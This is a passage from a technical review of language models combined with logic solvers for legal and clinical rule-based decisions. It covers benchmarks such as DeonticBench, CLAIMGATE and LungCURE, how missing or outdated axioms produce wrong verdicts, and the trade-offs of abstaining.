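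Accepting an answer only when two runs agreed cut GPT-5's errors from nine to six and doubled its abstentions to ten. The cost rose from $15.78 to $29.28, because the errors removed were apparently ones to which the formula assigns no cost. The paper's discussion gives $15.78 as the cost of this stricter version, but its table lists that figure for a single run. GPT-4.1 had one more right answer than GPT-5 but cost $248 a case, with a margin of error of $342, so a few large mistakes dominate the measure. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same answer by reasoning in words and by using the prepared rules, it made no errors but abstained on 53 cases.

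Preparing the rules in advance also means that somebody has to maintain them. *DeonticBench* considers a permanent library of translated statutes but instead generates the rules afresh for each case, so that a bad translation affects only one case and changes in the law are easier to follow.

### DeonticBench

In the published *DeonticBench* tests, a model that used Prolog had to write both the rules and the facts. The scores come from small sets of hard cases. To choose them, the researchers ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every task, kept the cases in which at least one Prolog program failed, and removed the ambiguous ones by hand. The models would therefore score higher on ordinary cases, and the selection is somewhat unfair to Prolog.

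o3's scores depended heavily on the task. The rows for tax amounts and baggage fees show the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show macro-F1, which averages separate scores for "yes" and "no" cases, so a model that always answers "yes" does badly.

| Task | Hard cases | In words | Prolog | Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| True or false claims about tax | 30 | 59.5 | 32.3 | 29.5 |
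| Baggage fees | 80 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 52.6 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Housing law | 78 | 20.8 | 39.6 | 43.0 |

The paper gives 44.4% as the best result on tax amounts and GPT-4.1's 46.6% as the best on housing, though its full tables contain slightly higher scores of 45.8% and 46.8%. Because there are so few cases, the margin of error on the tax figures is about plus or minus 15 points. Writing Prolog lowered the scores of seven of the eight general-purpose models on true or false claims about tax. On tax amounts, it raised the scores of four models and lowered those of the other four. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fell from 41% when answering in words to 22% when writing Prolog.

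Examples greatly raised the baggage scores, probably because every case uses the same airline's policy, so the examples supplied rules already translated. The tax cases also share a statute, but each example encodes only the parts relevant to its own case.

The hardest baggage cases require choosing which bags count as free. In one case, a business-class passenger checks four bags and may take two free, and free bags have a higher weight limit. The lowest total, including the ticket, is $1,166, with a 54-pound bag counted as one of the free ones. Treating the first two bags on the list as free adds $70. A solver can try every pair, but a model reasoning in words may not detect that there is a choice.

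The causes of failure also differed between tax and housing law in the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. When the models calculated tax amounts without being given examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, 35% were wrong rules and 13% were arithmetic. In housing law, over 90% were wrong rules. Good rules written in advance would remove most of the housing errors, but not the factual errors that were the largest group in tax.

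The housing scores need particular caution. Every model that answered in words scored below 33, while random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced set. These models consistently disagreed with the expected answers, some of which look doubtful. One published example asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court. The expected answer is yes, but under the statute this is true only where no district court operates. If many answers are like this, Prolog's higher scores may partly come from random errors, which would push a score of 20 up towards 50.

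*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on the same hard cases. It put the statute in a file and let models search it, read parts of it and run Python, without requiring them to write Prolog. In the best set-up, GPT-5.2's score on tax amounts rose from 30% to 60% and the largest Qwen3.5 model's from 53% to 77%, but a smaller Qwen3.5 model's fell from 34% to 11%. About a quarter of the open-weight models' runs in this set-up exceeded the ten-minute limit, which explains some of their failures.

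The two papers also report different baselines. GPT-5.1, answering in words, got 16% of the hard tax questions right in *DeonticBench* and 54% in the later paper. Differences in prompts or settings presumably explain the gap, and they affect the scores here more than the choice between words and Prolog does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all since released stronger models.

### Contracts compiled once

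*Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (Sójka and Kowalczyk, 2026) used four commercial contracts to test rules written in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated each contract's calculations into a graph of conditions, price brackets and formulas, and a legal engineer reviewed the result. For each new event, such as a shipment, a small model chose the relevant clause and passed the facts to a program that calculated the answer. The comparison models read the whole contract for each event.

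On 400 artificial events, the compiled contracts gave the right answer 99.5% of the time, against 82.8% for the best comparison model, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning. Almost all the difference came from two contracts. On a transport contract with 76 branches and price brackets, the compiled version was right 98% of the time and GPT-5.2 46%. But GPT-5.2 was right 99% of the time on an energy contract with a single pricing formula.

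The comparison models rarely made mistakes in arithmetic. Sójka and Kowalczyk attribute 71% of these models' errors to tracking the wrong state. For example, a model might multiply the distance by the rate correctly but use the rate for a lighter class of shipment. The compiled system made only two errors, both in applying the rules to the case. The small model called the wrong clause once and left out some of the facts once.

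The researchers tested their own commercial product against models that could neither run code nor search for the relevant clause. Another language model classified the errors. The product has handled about 1,000 real billing events a month for over a year, but the paper does not report its accuracy on them. Sójka and Kowalczyk treat human review as mandatory because one badly compiled clause affects every later transaction.

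### The smallest change that restores compliance

A solver can also find what would have to change for the verdict to be different. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* applies this to 87 penalty decisions by Taiwan's financial regulator. In one, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk capital. The law requires an improvement plan and other measures when this ratio is below 150%, and the insurer had submitted a plan but had not carried it out.

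The solver first combines the rules, the facts and the statement "there is no penalty". It returns UNSAT, which here means that the insurer broke the law. In the second step, the rules stay fixed and the facts become preferences. The solver looks for a lawful situation x that keeps as many of the facts as possible:

maximise Σ wᵢ sᵢ(x), subject to the rules being true in x

Here sᵢ(x) is 1 if fact i stays the same and 0 if it changes, and wᵢ is the fact's weight, normally 1. The solver returns a single change, which is to carry out the plan.

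That advice may be incomplete, because at this level of capital the encoding requires two further measures, `person_removed` and `asset_approved`, which the account of the case doesn't mention. The system leaves unmentioned facts open instead of treating them as false, which avoids an unfounded accusation in the first step. In the second step, though, the solver can set both to "true" without penalty, so carrying out the plan is enough only if the insurer had already taken these measures. Because all changes have equal weight, the solver also counts them regardless of difficulty. Raising the insurer's capital to 200% would change one fact too, so it would count as an equally small correction.

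The model's code was correct on the first attempt in 75 of 87 cases (86.2%). This is encouraging, but the test cannot show how often the system would flag a compliant company, because every case was a known violation and the system rewrote any code that failed to find one. The solver also scored 100% at restoring compliance, against 33% for a language model alone, but the correct answers were taken from the solver's own results.

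### When reasoning in words is enough

Solvers help most with long calculations, many branches and searches through alternatives. For short yes-or-no questions, a good model reasoning in words does as well or better. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It gave twelve models the SARA cases with hand-written Prolog rules, so the models had to translate only the facts and the question.

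On tax amounts, Prolog helped every model, but the benefit shrank as the models improved. GPT-4o rose from 10% to 82%, and GPT-5.1 only from 82% to 83%. On true or false claims, every model did better answering in words than with Prolog. The gap was largest for claims that needed no arithmetic, where GPT-5 scored 90% in words and 81% with Prolog. Deciding whether someone is a dependant takes little logic, so fitting the facts about a family into fixed predicates is probably harder than answering the question.

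Some of the models may have seen the SARA cases in training, so Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed the numbers in the cases and the rules. On claims involving arithmetic, GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 73% when it reasoned in words but stayed at 95% when it used Prolog. The new false claims may have been harder to reject than the originals because they differed from the true tax by only 1–5%. On tax amounts, GPT-5's score fell by only six points when it reasoned in words, and o4-mini's fell by 15 points when it used Prolog, so the results do not fully support the paper's claim that Prolog is more stable.

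Other studies find a similar division. *PrologMCP* (2026) reports that models in reasoning mode and models that used Prolog both scored perfectly on logic problems at every depth tested. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that solvers helped with puzzles that, like the baggage problem, require repeatedly trying an option and backing out of it.

A calculation may not need a logic solver either. In Sadowski and Chudziak's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 97% when it wrote ordinary Python for each case and 77% when it used the prepared rules. The test counted answers within 10% of the right amount as correct. The more recent tax-form experiments support this, since most of the gain came from having the model write a program.

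## How a retrieval error becomes a wrong verdict

A solver can correctly apply every axiom it receives and still reach a wrong verdict because the search left one out. In some logics a missing axiom can only leave a question open, but in others it can turn a refusal into an approval.

### What a missing axiom does

SMT solvers use classical logic, which is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Let F be the full rule base, R the axioms the search returned, and C a conclusion. The facts of the case stay the same throughout.

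If R ⊆ F and R ⊨ C, then F ⊨ C.

If the retrieved axioms R entail a conclusion C (written R ⊨ C), then C is true in every situation that R allows. The other axioms in the full rule base F can only rule out some of those situations, so C remains true in the rest. An incomplete search therefore cannot produce a conclusion that F would not support. It can only lose conclusions, and the solver then reports that the question is undetermined.

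In a monotonic logic, the search needs to find only one set of axioms that entails the conclusion. Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, call such a set a "justification" if removing any one axiom would break the entailment. Once the system has a justification, the axioms the search missed don't affect whether the conclusion follows.

The closed-world assumption removes this guarantee, because it treats failure to prove p as proof of "not p". If retrieval misses the axiom needed to prove p, the system concludes "not p" and can then apply any rule that has "not p" as a condition. Such a logic is non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion, so omitting one can produce a conclusion that the full set of rules would not support. The system therefore needs to retrieve every rule that could prove p, as well as a justification for its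 conclusion.

Four Prolog rules for an invented benefit show both effects.

```
% Rule 1
eligible(X) :- resident(X), low_income(X), \+ excluded(X).
% Rule 2
excluded(X) :- student(X), \+ exempt(X).
% Rule 3
exempt(X) :- cares_for_child(X).
% Rule 4
low_income(X) :- income(X, I), I < 12000.
```

Nadia and Tom are resident students, each with an income of £9,000. Nadia cares for a child and Tom doesn't, so only she is eligible. The table shows what happens when the search misses one rule. In the classical version, each rule is an "if and only if" definition, and the solver has all the facts about both people.

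| Missing rule | Prolog: Nadia | Prolog: Tom | Classical: Nadia | Classical: Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Granted | Denied | Granted | Denied |
| 1, eligibility | False denial | Denied, like everyone else | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 2, exclusion | Granted, but not because of her child | False grant | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 3, exemption | False denial | Denied, like every other student | Undetermined | Undetermined |
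| 4, low income | False denial | Denied, but because of his income | Undetermined | Denied, for the right reason |

With one rule missing, Prolog gives a verdict every time and is wrong in four cases out of eight. The classical solver is never wrong but decides only one case. (Standard Prolog stops with an error if a predicate has no rules or facts at all, unless the programmer has declared it in advance. The table assumes such declarations. The error would also not appear if `exempt` had two rules and the search missed one of them.)

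The direction of the error depends on the number of "nots" between the missing rule and the verdict. One "not" separates the exclusion from eligibility, so losing the exclusion can only help an applicant. Two separate the exemption from eligibility, and none separate Rules 1 and 4 from it, so losing any of these can only hurt. A designer can work out the direction for every rule in advance, provided that no rule affects the verdict through both an odd and an even number of "nots". The rules with an odd number deserve the most testing, because losing one can cause a wrongful grant, which people seldom report.

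Half of the Prolog verdicts with a missing rule are correct, but only by luck. If a test set contained only childless students, the program would pass even with rule 1, 3 or 4 missing. Without rule 2, the program is also right to pay Nadia, but if her child moved out, it would keep paying her even though she would no longer qualify.

A language model that applies the axioms in words may instead supply a missing rule from memory. In one example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logic problems, a model wrote a proof that left out a rule needed to link two facts to a conclusion. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language models that graded the proof accepted it. In a legal system, filling in rules this way would make some verdicts correct despite the retrieval error, but would base others on a rule that no longer exists.

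### Outdated and contradictory axioms

A search can also return too much. An outdated axiom can change a solver's verdict, though an irrelevant one does not. Suppose the council has lowered the income limit from £14,000 to £12,000, and the search returns both versions. Omar, who is not a student, earns £13,000. Prolog counts him as low-income because he meets the old limit, so he gets a false grant. Two versions of an exclusion could instead wrongly deny someone a grant, since Prolog would exclude anyone whom either version excludes.

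In the classical version, the two definitions contradict each other:

- LowIncome(x) ↔ Income(x) < 14,000
- LowIncome(x) ↔ Income(x) < 12,000

Omar has a low income under the old definition but not under the current one. Given his income, the two definitions contradict each other, so the solver returns UNSAT whatever hypothesis it tests. It would "prove" both that Omar is eligible and that he is not. A compliance check that counts UNSAT as a pass would therefore pass vacuously. This does not violate monotonicity, because the old definition is not in the current rule base, so R is not a subset of F.

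Checking the axioms without a case would not reveal the problem, because the two definitions can both be true as long as nobody earns between £12,000 and £14,000. Nadia earns £9,000, so her case runs normally. The solver therefore has to check consistency with the facts of each case. The usual two runs for a hypothesis H, "P and H" and "P and not H", are enough, because both return UNSAT only when the premises P contradict each other.

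Language models also prove conclusions less reliably when they are given irrelevant axioms. Yang and colleagues gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, axioms from a large medical terminology and asked it to pick out those needed for a conclusion and then prove it. With equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant axioms, about 74% of its outputs were properly formatted and contained a fully correct proof. With twenty irrelevant axioms for every relevant one, the share fell to about 35%. A limit of 5,000 tokens on each output may explain part of the drop, since far fewer outputs had the right format.

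### Four axioms at 95% each

The student benefit needs four axioms. If the search finds each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it returns all four with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. For ten axioms the figure is 60%. To return all four 95% of the time, the search would have to find each one 98.7% of the time.

The misses are probably not independent, because one cause can affect several axioms at once. A vague question makes all of them harder to find, and a system that follows dependencies cannot reach the exemption if it has missed the exclusion. Without assuming independence, the chance of finding all four could be from 80%, if the misses never coincide, to 95%, if they always do, so the 81% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

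Data from *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) can test the assumption of independence. The paper tested eleven models on 96 invented scenarios, each of which required five rules from a list of 200 in the prompt. On average, the models cited 59% of the required rules. If the citations were independent, about 7% of the answers would cite all five, or about 9% after allowing for differences between the models. In fact 28% did, so the misses tended to cluster in the same answers. The models read the rules from a list instead of searching an index, but misses in a real search probably cluster too.

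Which axiom is missing matters more. An average retrieval rate of 95% might mean 99%, 99% and 97% for three of the rules but 85% for the exemption, since exceptions are usually the hardest to find. The program would then wrongly refuse students with children about 15% of the time because of the missing exemption alone. If few applicants are students with children, these refusals would barely raise the overall error rate.

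### How much of the error comes from retrieval

Better retrieval would fix only some of the wrong answers in these experiments. In *RuleWeaver*, when all five required rules came from the same kind of source, GPT-5.5 cited 69% of them and, according to a judge model, correctly applied 75% of those it cited. When the rules came from a mixture of government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, average recall across all the models fell from 65% to 53%.

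Even when the prompt contained only the five required rules, MiniMax-M2.7 cited just 85% of them. When the prompt contained 200 rules, it cited 58% of the required ones. Among responses that cited all five, about two thirds misapplied at least one rule, and about two thirds fell short in the final answer. Models correctly applied 35% of the rules with exceptions, the lowest rate for any rule type, but the highest rate was only 43%.

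These scores probably understate what the same models can do. Yu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could and made the rules deliberately convoluted. They also counted a rule as missed if the model used it without citing its identifier.

*LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates retrieval from application more clearly. Legal experts spent seven months building a graph of the Chinese Civil Code that records which articles are prerequisites, exceptions or special cases of others. *LEGO* then tests several search methods on 723 civil-law questions from the national judicial examination. The same small model, Qwen3-8B, answers from the first eight articles each method returns.

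| Source of the articles | Share of needed articles returned | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No articles | None | 25.5% |
| Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| Embedding search of whole articles | 68.4% | 29.6% |
| Search using the expert graph | 72.5% | 30.3% |
| The correct articles, supplied directly | 100% | 31.1% |

Raising recall from 28% to 100% increased accuracy by only about two percentage points. A detailed prompt on how to apply the articles helped much more, raising accuracy with the expert graph to 40.5%. With that prompt, supplying the correct articles directly gave 41.2%, a net gain of five correct answers. A stronger model might make better use of the extra articles, so recall may matter more in current systems.

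Of the full system's 430 wrong answers, the largest category is "incorrect provision selection", with 158 answers (36.74%). This category can include retrieval failures, but it also includes cases where the model had the right article and relied on another, because Chen and colleagues classified each answer by the first reasoning step that made it unrecoverable. Most of the 158 are probably such cases, since supplying the correct articles gained only five questions. Another 89 answers (20.70%) skipped a prerequisite, and 30 (6.98%) applied a general rule without testing an exception. Similarly, choosing the wrong rule caused 31% of the errors on tax amounts in *DeonticBench*, even when the models had worked examples.

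One exam question concerns a man who transfers a mortgage to a bank without the debt it secures. The bank registers the transfer and relies on the register in good faith. The general rules on registration suggest that the transfer is valid, but Article 407 forbids transferring a mortgage separately from its debt. All 13 comparison systems, including GPT-5, applied the general rules and accepted the transfer, which is the same kind of error as Tom's false grant. Chen and colleagues' system got it right. (They chose the example from the 20 questions that only their system answered correctly.)

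On another question from that group, Chen and colleagues' system gave the right answer for an incomplete reason. A delivery worker leaves Wang's milk in Zhang's box, and Zhang throws it away without checking the label. According to the exam, Zhang has committed no legal wrong. The system rejected liability for damage only because Zhang had not destroyed the milk intentionally. The option also covered negligence, which the system never addressed, although Wang's name was on the package.

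### Fire-safety answers with a provision withheld

In South Korean fire-safety law, a rule often depends on a definition in another document. *Beyond Case Law* introduces SearchFireSafety, a benchmark built from 131 statutes and regulations split into 4,467 passages. Acts leave details to decrees, and decrees leave further details to rules and technical standards. For example, a floor counts as "windowless", and so needs extra equipment such as sprinklers, if its openings cover no more than a thirtieth of its area. The fire-safety decree contains this test but takes its method of measuring area from a decree under the Building Act.

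The first part of the benchmark has 876 questions from the public, with official answers from the National Fire Agency. The researchers compared ordinary searches with a method that also uses citations. This method takes the 15 best results and raises the score of every passage they cite. It also gives a smaller bonus to passages that many others cite. The table shows the share of needed passages that each search returned.

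| Search | First 10 results | First 50 results |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 23.4% | 40.6% |
| Small Qwen3 embedding model | 48.7% | 69.0% |
| The same, with citations | 53.3% | 73.5% |
| BGE-M3 embedding model | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| The same, with citations | 54.7% | 74.6% |
| BGE-M3 with training on these regulations | 57.3% | 75.2% |
| The same, with citations | 58.4% | 76.3% |

The paper describes the gain from citations as substantial, which is fair for the Qwen3 model but not for BGE-M3, where it was one or two points. Within the first ten results, training BGE-M3 on the regulations helped more than using citations did. The questions needed only 1.5 passages on average, so there was often no second passage to find through a citation. The method also only adjusts a ranking. A system that fetched every cited definition might do better, but the experiment did not include one. Even the best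 search left almost a quarter of the needed passages outside the first 50 results.

In the second part, the researchers deliberately withheld a provision. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions from pairs of linked provisions, and the researchers removed those answerable from the first provision alone, leaving 3,395. Each model answered every question once with both provisions and once with only the first. With only the first, the correct choice was "cannot be determined", and the prompt told the model to choose it if the documents did not contain the answer.

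| Model | No documents: correct | Both provisions: correct | One withheld: abstained | One withheld: answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 72.1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 51.3% | 48.7% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 43.0% | 57.0% |

The four smaller models answered about half the time when the documents could not support an answer. The benchmark counts every such answer as an error, but many may have been legally correct, since the same models got 56–65% right with no documents. Even so, a building owner cannot check an answer that has no source. Answering from memory is also risky because South Korea reorganised its fire code in 2022, and the researchers report that models such as GPT-4o often cite the old standards.

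GPT-4o also abstained on 13.4% of the questions even when it had both provisions, though it gave a wrong answer to only 1.3% in that condition. All five models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are less useful now than the method, which any agency could repeat by deleting known provisions from its own rule base.

When the researchers trained the two Qwen3 models further on legal text, both improved with no documents and with both provisions, but they abstained less often when one provision was missing. The researchers suggest that the training made the models more fluent and more committed to answering, but worse at judging their own uncertainty. A simpler explanation may be that the training text covered some of the withheld provisions, so the models could answer from memory more often. In either case, a specialised legal model needs its own test with missing provisions,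 because it can score higher with complete documents and still behave worse when a provision is missing.

GPT-4o graded the written answers to the public's questions, including its own. It marked 24.5% of its own answers correct without documents, 44.0% with five retrieved passages and 59.0% with the right passages. Retrieval errors therefore lowered the score by about 15 points, while a larger share of answers, 41%, failed even with the right passages. However, the grader was rather strict, and a human check found that it wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%.

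### Turning misses into abstentions

*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara et al., 2026) describes a system designed to withhold judgement when it lacks a rule. It checks what people say about the law in spoken conversations, such as traffic stops in Florida or Texas. For each claim, a search retrieves five rules. A small language model restates the claim and chooses one rule or none. If it chooses a rule, it quotes it and decides whether the claim and the rule mean the same thing. Ordinary code then converts the model's output into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". The model can cite only a retrieved rule, and if it cites none, the verdict is always "not covered".

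The researchers tested the system on 141 claims they had written themselves. They defined a serious error as calling a true claim false or a false claim true.

| Version | Correct | Serious errors | Claims given a definite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.1% | 5 | 72% |
| No retrieval | 59.6% | 20 | 68% |
| Correct rule always included | 85.8% | 7 | 79% |
| Ten rules instead of five | 85.1% | 10 | 82% |
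| Short passages without the rest of the section | 75.9% | 15 | 78% |
| Model states the verdict directly | 78.7% | 13 | 77% |

The search missed the right rule for 20 of the 125 claims that had one. Thirteen of these misses ended in "not covered", so most left the user without an answer but did not mislead them. Always including the correct rule raised accuracy but did not reduce serious errors, which went from five to seven, a change well within chance. The remaining serious errors therefore came mainly from comparing the claim with the rule. In one, the model supported the claim that police cannot arrest someone over a seat-belt ticket by citing a Supreme Court case that holds the opposite.

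At least one serious error began when the search failed to find the Texas statute on implied consent to alcohol testing, and the model decided the claim from a federal case instead. Having the model abstain when there is no relevant rule does not prevent such errors if the search returns a plausible substitute. Showing the model only a short passage tripled the number of serious errors, probably because the passage often lacked a definition or qualification found elsewhere in the section.

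When Forcha and colleagues tested 148 claims about allergies, retrieval again cut serious errors from 20 to 5. Both tests used small samples, and the developers wrote the claims, which were cleaner than real speech. For the traffic claims, the margin of error on the five serious errors runs from one to nine.

### Three-valued verdicts and their cost

A program can get the same protection by treating something as false only when there are grounds to do so. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests models on this "local closed-world assumption".

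1. If the rules and facts prove a claim, it is true.
2. If they don't, but the record explicitly states that the claim is false, it is false.
3. In all other cases, the claim is false if its predicate is on a list of complete predicates, and unknown if it is not.

Facts and rules both need a completeness check. A university's enrolment register may be complete for `student`, but an application form with no question about children is not complete for `cares_for_child`. A predicate that depends on rules is complete only if the system has loaded every rule that can establish it. The rule base can store the number of such rules for each predicate. If `exempt` should have one rule and the search returns none, the program then treats the exemption as unknown.

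The unknown value then passes through the other rules. "Not unknown" is unknown, "unknown and true" is unknown, and "unknown and false" is false. If the exemption rule is missing, the exclusion becomes unknown for both students, and so does their eligibility. If the income rule is missing, Nadia's eligibility is unknown, but the program can still refuse Tom because his exclusion alone makes him ineligible. These results match the classical columns of the table.

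Counting the rules detects only search failures. If nobody encoded the exemption, the stored count would be zero and the program would wrongly treat `exempt` as complete. Comparing the rule base with the citations in the source text can catch some of these gaps, for example when one section limits another but no axiom records the link.

A language model is a weaker check. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini was good at recognising whether a set of axioms was sufficient for a conclusion, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.93. But the logic they used has no negation, so the experiment tested only missing axioms that break a chain of reasoning, and a missing exception does not break one.

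Some models also have trouble following an explicit list of complete predicates. *ClosureBench* presents each of 320 scenarios three times, treating missing information as unknown, as false, or as false only for listed predicates. In 192 scenarios the right answer changes with the instruction. Llama 4 Maverick answered all three versions correctly in 99% of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 77% and Llama 4 Scout in 18%. DeepSeek was mostly too cautious. It never closed a predicate that should have stayed open, but it correctly answered "false" for listed predicates only 62% of the time. Ordinary code can follow the three steps without error, so there is little reason to leave them to a model. The benchmark's rules contain no "not" conditions, so it does not test how a missing exclusion creates a false grant.

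Overly cautious models ask needless questions. When the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 22% of the cases where the record already justified a denial, and Llama 4 Scout in 46%. In Forcha and colleagues' traffic test, the full system left 23 of the 125 answerable claims without a verdict. Retrieving ten rules instead of five added seven correct answers but five serious errors. That trade-off might be acceptable in a training tool, but probably not for a driver arguing with a police officer.

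An office can decide whether the system should give a verdict or abstain by comparing the expected costs. If a verdict has probability p of being wrong, an error costs E and an abstention costs A, giving the verdict is cheaper when p × E < A. If an abstention costs £50 and a wrongful refusal costs £1,000, the system should issue a refusal only when the chance of error is below 5%. Wrongful grants and wrongful refusals need separate values of E because different people bear the cost.

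Abstentions create less work for caseworkers if the system records why it stopped. If a rule is missing, it can search again for that predicate before involving anyone. If a fact is missing, it can ask the applicant one question. A caseworker then needs to see only the cases that are still undetermined.

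## Clinical guidelines as executable rules

In a clinical guideline, a medical body reviews the research on a condition and recommends how to diagnose or treat it. Many recommendations have the same "if … then" form as a legal rule, but guidelines differ from statutes in ways that affect translation. They grade their advice by the strength of the evidence, so an instruction to "offer" a scan is firmer than one to "consider" it. Many "if" clauses depend on a cut-off for a measurement that may not have been taken. The right action can also depend on what has already happened, as in a back pain guideline that separates a first episode within 12 weeks from pain in the same period that has not improved after one to six weeks. Most guidelines cover a single disease, although many patients have several. Doctors may also depart from the advice when a patient's circumstances justify it.

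By the 1990s researchers had formats for writing guidelines as programs. Arden Syntax put each decision in a separate module that ran on hospital data, and PROforma represented a guideline as a network of tasks. Both needed extensive manual work, as Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*. The current standard, Clinical Quality Language, works with patient records in a shared format but is still slow to write. Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PathWISE*, cite a project in which experts had to help write 296 rules.

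### From a recommendation to a function

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) converts guidelines in three main steps. A recommendation from NICE, which writes guidelines for England and Wales, can illustrate them. NICE advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have lost weight and have at least one of the following: diarrhoea, constipation, nausea, vomiting, back pain, abdominal pain or new-onset diabetes.

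First, a language model extracts the recommendation and sorts it into fields, as with a legal rule, adding the grade of evidence where available. Next, it arranges the conditions as a decision tree. The tree here has three questions, about age, weight loss and the other problems, and a "no" to any of them leads to "no recommendation". The last step turns the tree into a function.

```
def urgent_ct(age, weight_loss, other_problems):
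    if age < 60: return "no recommendation"
    if not weight_loss: return "no recommendation"
    if other_problems == 0: return "no recommendation"
    return "consider urgent CT"
```

"No recommendation" means only that this rule does not apply. A doctor may have another reason to scan someone of 58.

Shen and colleagues started with 37,970 documents and kept 841 American guidelines, which gave 3,796 usable recommendations and eventually 2,793 functions. The checks at each stage were automated, and almost all the losses after extraction came when a model checked the trees for completeness and clarity. The pipeline took at most eight recommendations from any document, so a function could easily lack an exception found elsewhere in its guideline.

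### NICE guidelines and referral decisions

Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate NICE guidance on pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programming, a relative of Prolog. The model extracted medical terms, then defined predicates, then wrote the rules. It translated the CT recommendation correctly and kept the word "consider" in the conclusion.

Three clinicians compared every rule with its source. They rated about 55% of the lung cancer translations correct, compared with 58% when the model wrote the rules in a single step. Chance could easily explain the difference. The pancreatic translations were better, but the prompt's six worked examples came from the pancreatic guideline, which gave the model an advantage.

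Most faulty rules had lost a detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also had difficulty with the order of procedures. One recommendation calls for a scan *before* the bile duct is drained, and the model consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate procedure. Some statements produced no rule because they do not concern individual patients, such as one that every regional cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain type of scan.

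The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions that oncologists had written from real cases. The program's recommendations were right 89% of the time, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have made. Seven of the 18 it missed were the same recommendation, which applies when a first scan leaves the diagnosis unclear. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors at this stage to missing or extra patient facts.

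Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *CPGPrompt*, leave more of the work to the language model. Their program follows a decision tree, and GPT-4o answers each question about the patient. They tested it on 323 cases that another model had written from the same trees. The program found every patient who needed a referral, which the paper presents as an important safety feature. But a program that referred everyone would have scored almost as well, because so few of the patients could safely stay with their own doctor.

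| Guideline | Cases needing referral | F1 for referral | F1 if everyone is referred | F1 for the exact pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 98 of 128 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Low back pain | 99 of 99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 91 of 96 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The published precision for headache implies that the program wrongly referred 21 or 22 of the 30 patients who needed no referral. It often referred patients even when their notes said "denies neurological deficits". Prostate cancer was easier because its guideline relies on blood test results, which can be compared with a numerical cut-off. For back pain, the model had trouble combining phrases about when the pain began and whether it had improved.

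### Models and rules with the same inputs

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in reading a patient's record from errors in applying the guideline, which the studies above do not do. It uses LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer records that includes the treatment plan each patient's doctor wrote.

The guidelines divide patients into nine treatment scenarios. If the cancer has spread to distant organs, the scenario depends on whether the tumour has a driver mutation that drugs can target, whether the cancer has progressed after earlier treatment, and whether there are only a few distant tumours. If it has not spread, the scenario depends on whether surgery has already removed it, then on the lymph nodes and the size and extent of the tumour. The rules check these conditions in a fixed order.

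In the matched comparison, every method received the same extracted facts and the correct cancer stage, so the methods differed only in how they chose a scenario. A simple keyword program used the doctor's plan to infer which scenario the doctor had followed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method chose that scenario. The plus signs mark successive additions to the model's prompt.

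| Method | All patients | Cancer not spread | Cancer spread | Right broad group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3 | 69.4 | 4.9 | 54.4 |
| + the guideline's entry rules, word for word | 59.5 | 69.2 | 49.1 | 75.2 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 94.2 |
| + nine worked examples | 35.4 | 58.2 | 11.0 | 93.3 |
| + a vote among five answers | 36.1 | 58.2 | 12.5 | 93.3 |
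| Model restricted to a fixed answer format, no reasoning | 12.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 51.7 |
| Rules run by code | 79.9 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 94.2 |

The rules beat the best prompt by 20 points. Most of that gap comes from patients whose cancer had spread; among the others, the rules led by only about four points. Step-by-step reasoning did not help the model pick the exact scenario, but it raised the share of answers in the right broad group from 75% to 94%, matching the rules. This means the model was mostly confusing neighbouring scenarios.

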